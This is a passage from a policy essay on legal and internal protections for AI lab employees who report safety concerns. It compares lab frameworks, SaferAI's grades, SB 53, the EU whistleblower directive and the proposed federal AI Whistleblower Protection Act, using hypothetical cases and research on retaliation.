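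The letter also drew criticism for saying little about what had gone wrong. Platformer found only one specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo in the accompanying New York Times article, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Readers couldn't tell whether the signers had strong evidence they weren't allowed to publish or very little evidence at all, but a regulator who could see the evidence in confidence might have been able to.

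### The labs' own channels

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the framework to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to create a way to report the officer's own conduct to the board. The current version still protects people who report breaches.

The officer who received these reports also approves training and release decisions. An evaluator who complained about a rushed test might therefore have been writing to the person who approved the launch. To bypass him, she would have had to accuse him of misconduct, even though she may only have wanted a longer test.

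OpenAI's safety framework lets staff report breaches under the company's general policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation. The framework doesn't specify when staff will get an answer or guarantee that a director will see the report. Google has an anonymous helpline and a rule against retaliation in its general code of conduct, which applies equally to bribery, harassment and doubtful safety tests.

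### Grades for written promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first published in December 2025) graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, including a strong "speak-up culture". The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks. One researcher gave each company an initial score on governance, from 0% if the framework didn't mention a subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

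| Company | Speak-up score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42 | 90% |
| Microsoft, xAI | 75% |
| OpenAI | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 10% |
| Amazon, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Naver | 0% |

Anthropic scored well for its anonymous reporting, its protection from retaliation and its promise on non-disparagement agreements. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, offered anonymous reporting and said it would deal with reports promptly. Stelling and colleagues disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

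These scores measure what companies wrote in one document, not what happens to people who speak up. OpenAI got only 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate, though the policy itself does make that promise. Google DeepMind likewise got no credit for Google's code of conduct. A company can also score highly and then break its commitments. Stelling and colleagues noted, for example, that xAI had committed in another part of its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document that normally reports them.

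The scores therefore don't show whether Meta (0%) punishes critics or whether evaluators at Anthropic (90%) feel safe. They are more useful to an employee who wants to know what her employer has publicly promised. They are also slightly out of date, because Stelling and colleagues graded a version of Anthropic's framework that the company has since replaced.

### An old law that already covered contracts

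In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about OpenAI's staff agreements. They said the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

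An SEC rule forbids anyone from obstructing people who want to report a possible breach of securities law, and a company can break it with a confidentiality agreement that it never enforces. The SEC has fined several firms over such agreements, including privately held ones. The complainants therefore needed to show only that OpenAI's paperwork discouraged people from talking to a regulator, not that its models were dangerous. The SEC generally doesn't confirm whether it is investigating, so outsiders can't tell what it made of the complaint.

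Securities law protects an evaluator only indirectly. It helps her if the company misled investors about a model's safety, but not if the company tested the model badly and told investors nothing about it.

### Laws written for AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers employees of companies that train the largest models if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The law protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's other rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

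Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and at least once a quarter they must show reports and responses to officers and directors, except any accused in the report. These rules give staff the deadlines and access to the board that the labs' own frameworks left vague.

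The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive is broader. It covers contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. A company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example if she reported through the proper channels and nobody acted in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

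The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and still answer the office's questions. The directive began protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act only about eight months later. An evaluator in San Francisco can also use the tool, but a European law may do little to protect her if a Californian employer dismisses her.

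The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and it went to the committee that handles labour law. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

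The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control the House and the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and since the bill has Democratic sponsors, someone could easily reintroduce it. A separate House proposal would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress replaced SB 53 without keeping its employee protections, staff could have less protection than they have now.

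Under the U.S. Senate bill, current and former employees and contractors could report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a manager. Their reports could cover a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. No contract could waive these rights. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department hadn't decided within 180 days, could go to court and have a jury trial. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and other damages.

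### A rushed test and a product for teenagers

In one hypothetical case, an evaluator thinks her lab's cyber test results are worthless because the lab cut the tests from three weeks to four days. In another, a researcher at the same lab thinks its chatbot makes some teenagers more isolated and more likely to harm themselves.

| | The rushed test | The product for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected if she reasonably believes the lab broke its published framework, misled the public about catastrophic risk, or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger | Probably not protected, because of both her job and the kind of harm |
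| EU directive | Protected if she reasonably believes the lab broke its testing duties under the AI Act | Protected if she can point to a breach of the AI Act or of consumer or data protection law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Protected if she reasonably believes the lab failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | The same condition, with no minimum number of victims |

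California's legislators had employees like the evaluator in mind, but a rushed test isn't illegal in itself. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If her lab's framework commits it to giving each model at least twenty attempts per task, and the team had time for only one, she can report a violation. If the framework only commits the lab to testing "as appropriate", she has less to report, because her managers can say that four days were appropriate. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use such discretionary language for important decisions, such as pausing development.

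None of these laws would help her by launch day. She has three days, so a monthly update would come too late, and labs sometimes replace their top model in less time than the European deadline allows for feedback. The laws may still protect her later for what she told her manager before the launch, and a regulator could look into the lab's testing before its next launch.

SB 53 does much less for the researcher. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving threats such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A chatbot could harm thousands of teenagers in separate incidents without meeting that definition. A researcher who studies users' wellbeing may also not count as a covered employee.

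She could turn to an older California law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute or regulation to a government agency or a manager. Since January 2026, the state has required companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to take extra precautions with children. If the lab ignored these requirements, she would have a breach to report. If it meets them and she still thinks the product is bad for teenagers, the older law would not protect her for reporting that concern, which is the gap the letter's signers described in 2024.

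The federal bill would partly close that gap, since it covers dangers to public health whether or not they break a law. But evidence that a product makes teenagers slightly lonelier on average may be neither "substantial" nor "specific" enough. The lab could also point to its parental controls as an appropriate response.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to remove the words about failing to respond. They argue that those words would require an employee to prove both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any step it had taken. The clause might also leave an employee's first conversation with her manager unprotected, because if she reports a danger the day she finds it, she can't yet say that the company has failed to respond.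 A generous judge could read the text differently, but the employee would have to count on that when deciding whether to speak.

The clause has some merit because it rewards a company for dealing with problems promptly. But the law could do the same by taking a good response into account when damages are set, without making the employee's protection depend on it.

Gitau and colleagues also noticed that the bill leaves out people who test a lab's models but work for another organization. An Apollo Research employee testing models at OpenAI has no employment contract with OpenAI, so she might have no claim if OpenAI pressed Apollo to remove her. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects staff who report fraud at listed companies, had a similar gap. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the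 law in 2010.

### How often do whistleblowers suffer?

Estimates of retaliation differ widely. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US non-profit, 44% of American employees who had reported misconduct said in 2017 that they had suffered retaliation, and 79% said so in 2020. Workplaces are unlikely to have changed that much in three years, so differences in how the surveys were done probably explain part of the gap. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as retaliation, and some may have misread a colleague's coldness.

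The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had been given significantly different duties. The study covered only frauds big enough to become public, so it would have missed employees whose managers quietly resolved their concerns. Someone about to accuse her company of a scandal has reason to worry about retaliation, but the figure is a poor guide to what happens to an evaluator who questions a sample size.

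Legal protection has often disappointed whistleblowers. The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of whistleblower claims under Sarbanes-Oxley and found that employees won only 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals. Some claims were surely weak, and some employees settled before a decision, but win rates this low would still have given employees little reason to feel protected.

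Retaliation is hard to prove partly because companies usually have another explanation for a dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

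Modern laws are meant to make such cases easier to win. Under both SB 53 and the federal bill, an employee has to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise. That would help an employee fired within weeks of reporting. It might also tempt someone who expects to lose her job for poor work to file a report first, though the company could rebut the presumption with her earlier performance reviews.

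An employee who wins her case might still not recover everything she lost. Suppose the Anthropic evaluator with $4.1 million of unvested options earns $400,000 a year and wins her job back after two years without work. Twice her lost pay comes to $1.6 million. According to Gitau and colleagues, the law on unvested equity is unsettled, so she might not recover the rest. An employee on a work visa may have to leave the country long before a court hears her case, and the bill doesn't protect her immigration status.

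### Do internal hotlines make companies safer?

The best evidence comes from ordinary companies. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports that employees had made through internal systems run by one large provider. Companies whose staff used the systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Over three years, a typical difference in use between companies was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements.

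As in Edmondson's hospital study, the organisations with more reports seem to have been better. Hotlines may let managers fix problems before they become lawsuits, but well-managed companies may also get more reports and fewer lawsuits for other reasons. The data cover fines and settlements, mostly for familiar kinds of misconduct, so they show little about whether a hotline would catch a faulty test of a new model.

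SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised summaries of employees' reports each year from 2027. These will provide a little evidence about AI labs, but a low number of reports could mean either that labs are careful or that staff are afraid to report.

### Does a legal channel spoil ordinary discussion?

People write differently when their words might end up in court. If an evaluator's e-mail about a weak test could be a protected disclosure, her manager may forward it to a lawyer, who may advise him not to discuss its substance. She would then get a polite acknowledgement instead of the argument about sample sizes she needed. To be protected, she may also have to describe a colleague's reasonable choice as a violation. If companies are fined for breaking their own frameworks, they may promise less, which would leave staff with less to cite.

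But a credible last resort may make ordinary conversation safer. A manager who knows that an ignored objection could reach the attorney general has a reason to answer it properly, and the employee may never need to mention the law. Confidential reporting in aviation didn't stop pilots from talking to one another. The SEC has reported in several years that roughly three-quarters or more of the company insiders it rewarded had first raised the problem internally. Those are only the successful cases, but they suggest that people don't usually rush to a regulator just because one is available.

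A whistleblower law that protects only reports to the government gives employees a reason to report there before raising a concern internally. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protected only people who had reported to the SEC. Someone who told her manager first and lost her job before contacting the agency couldn't use them. SB 53 and the federal bill avoid this problem by also protecting reports to managers.

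A lab can reduce the legal tension further by keeping technical objections separate from complaints. It could require a named person to answer an evaluator's note before the launch. Neither of them would be making an allegation, and the evaluator would need the formal channel only if nobody answered or somebody punished her for asking.

If the lab put that rule in its published safety framework, SB 53 would make it enforceable. An investigator may struggle to decide whether four days of testing were enough but could easily check whether anyone had answered her note.
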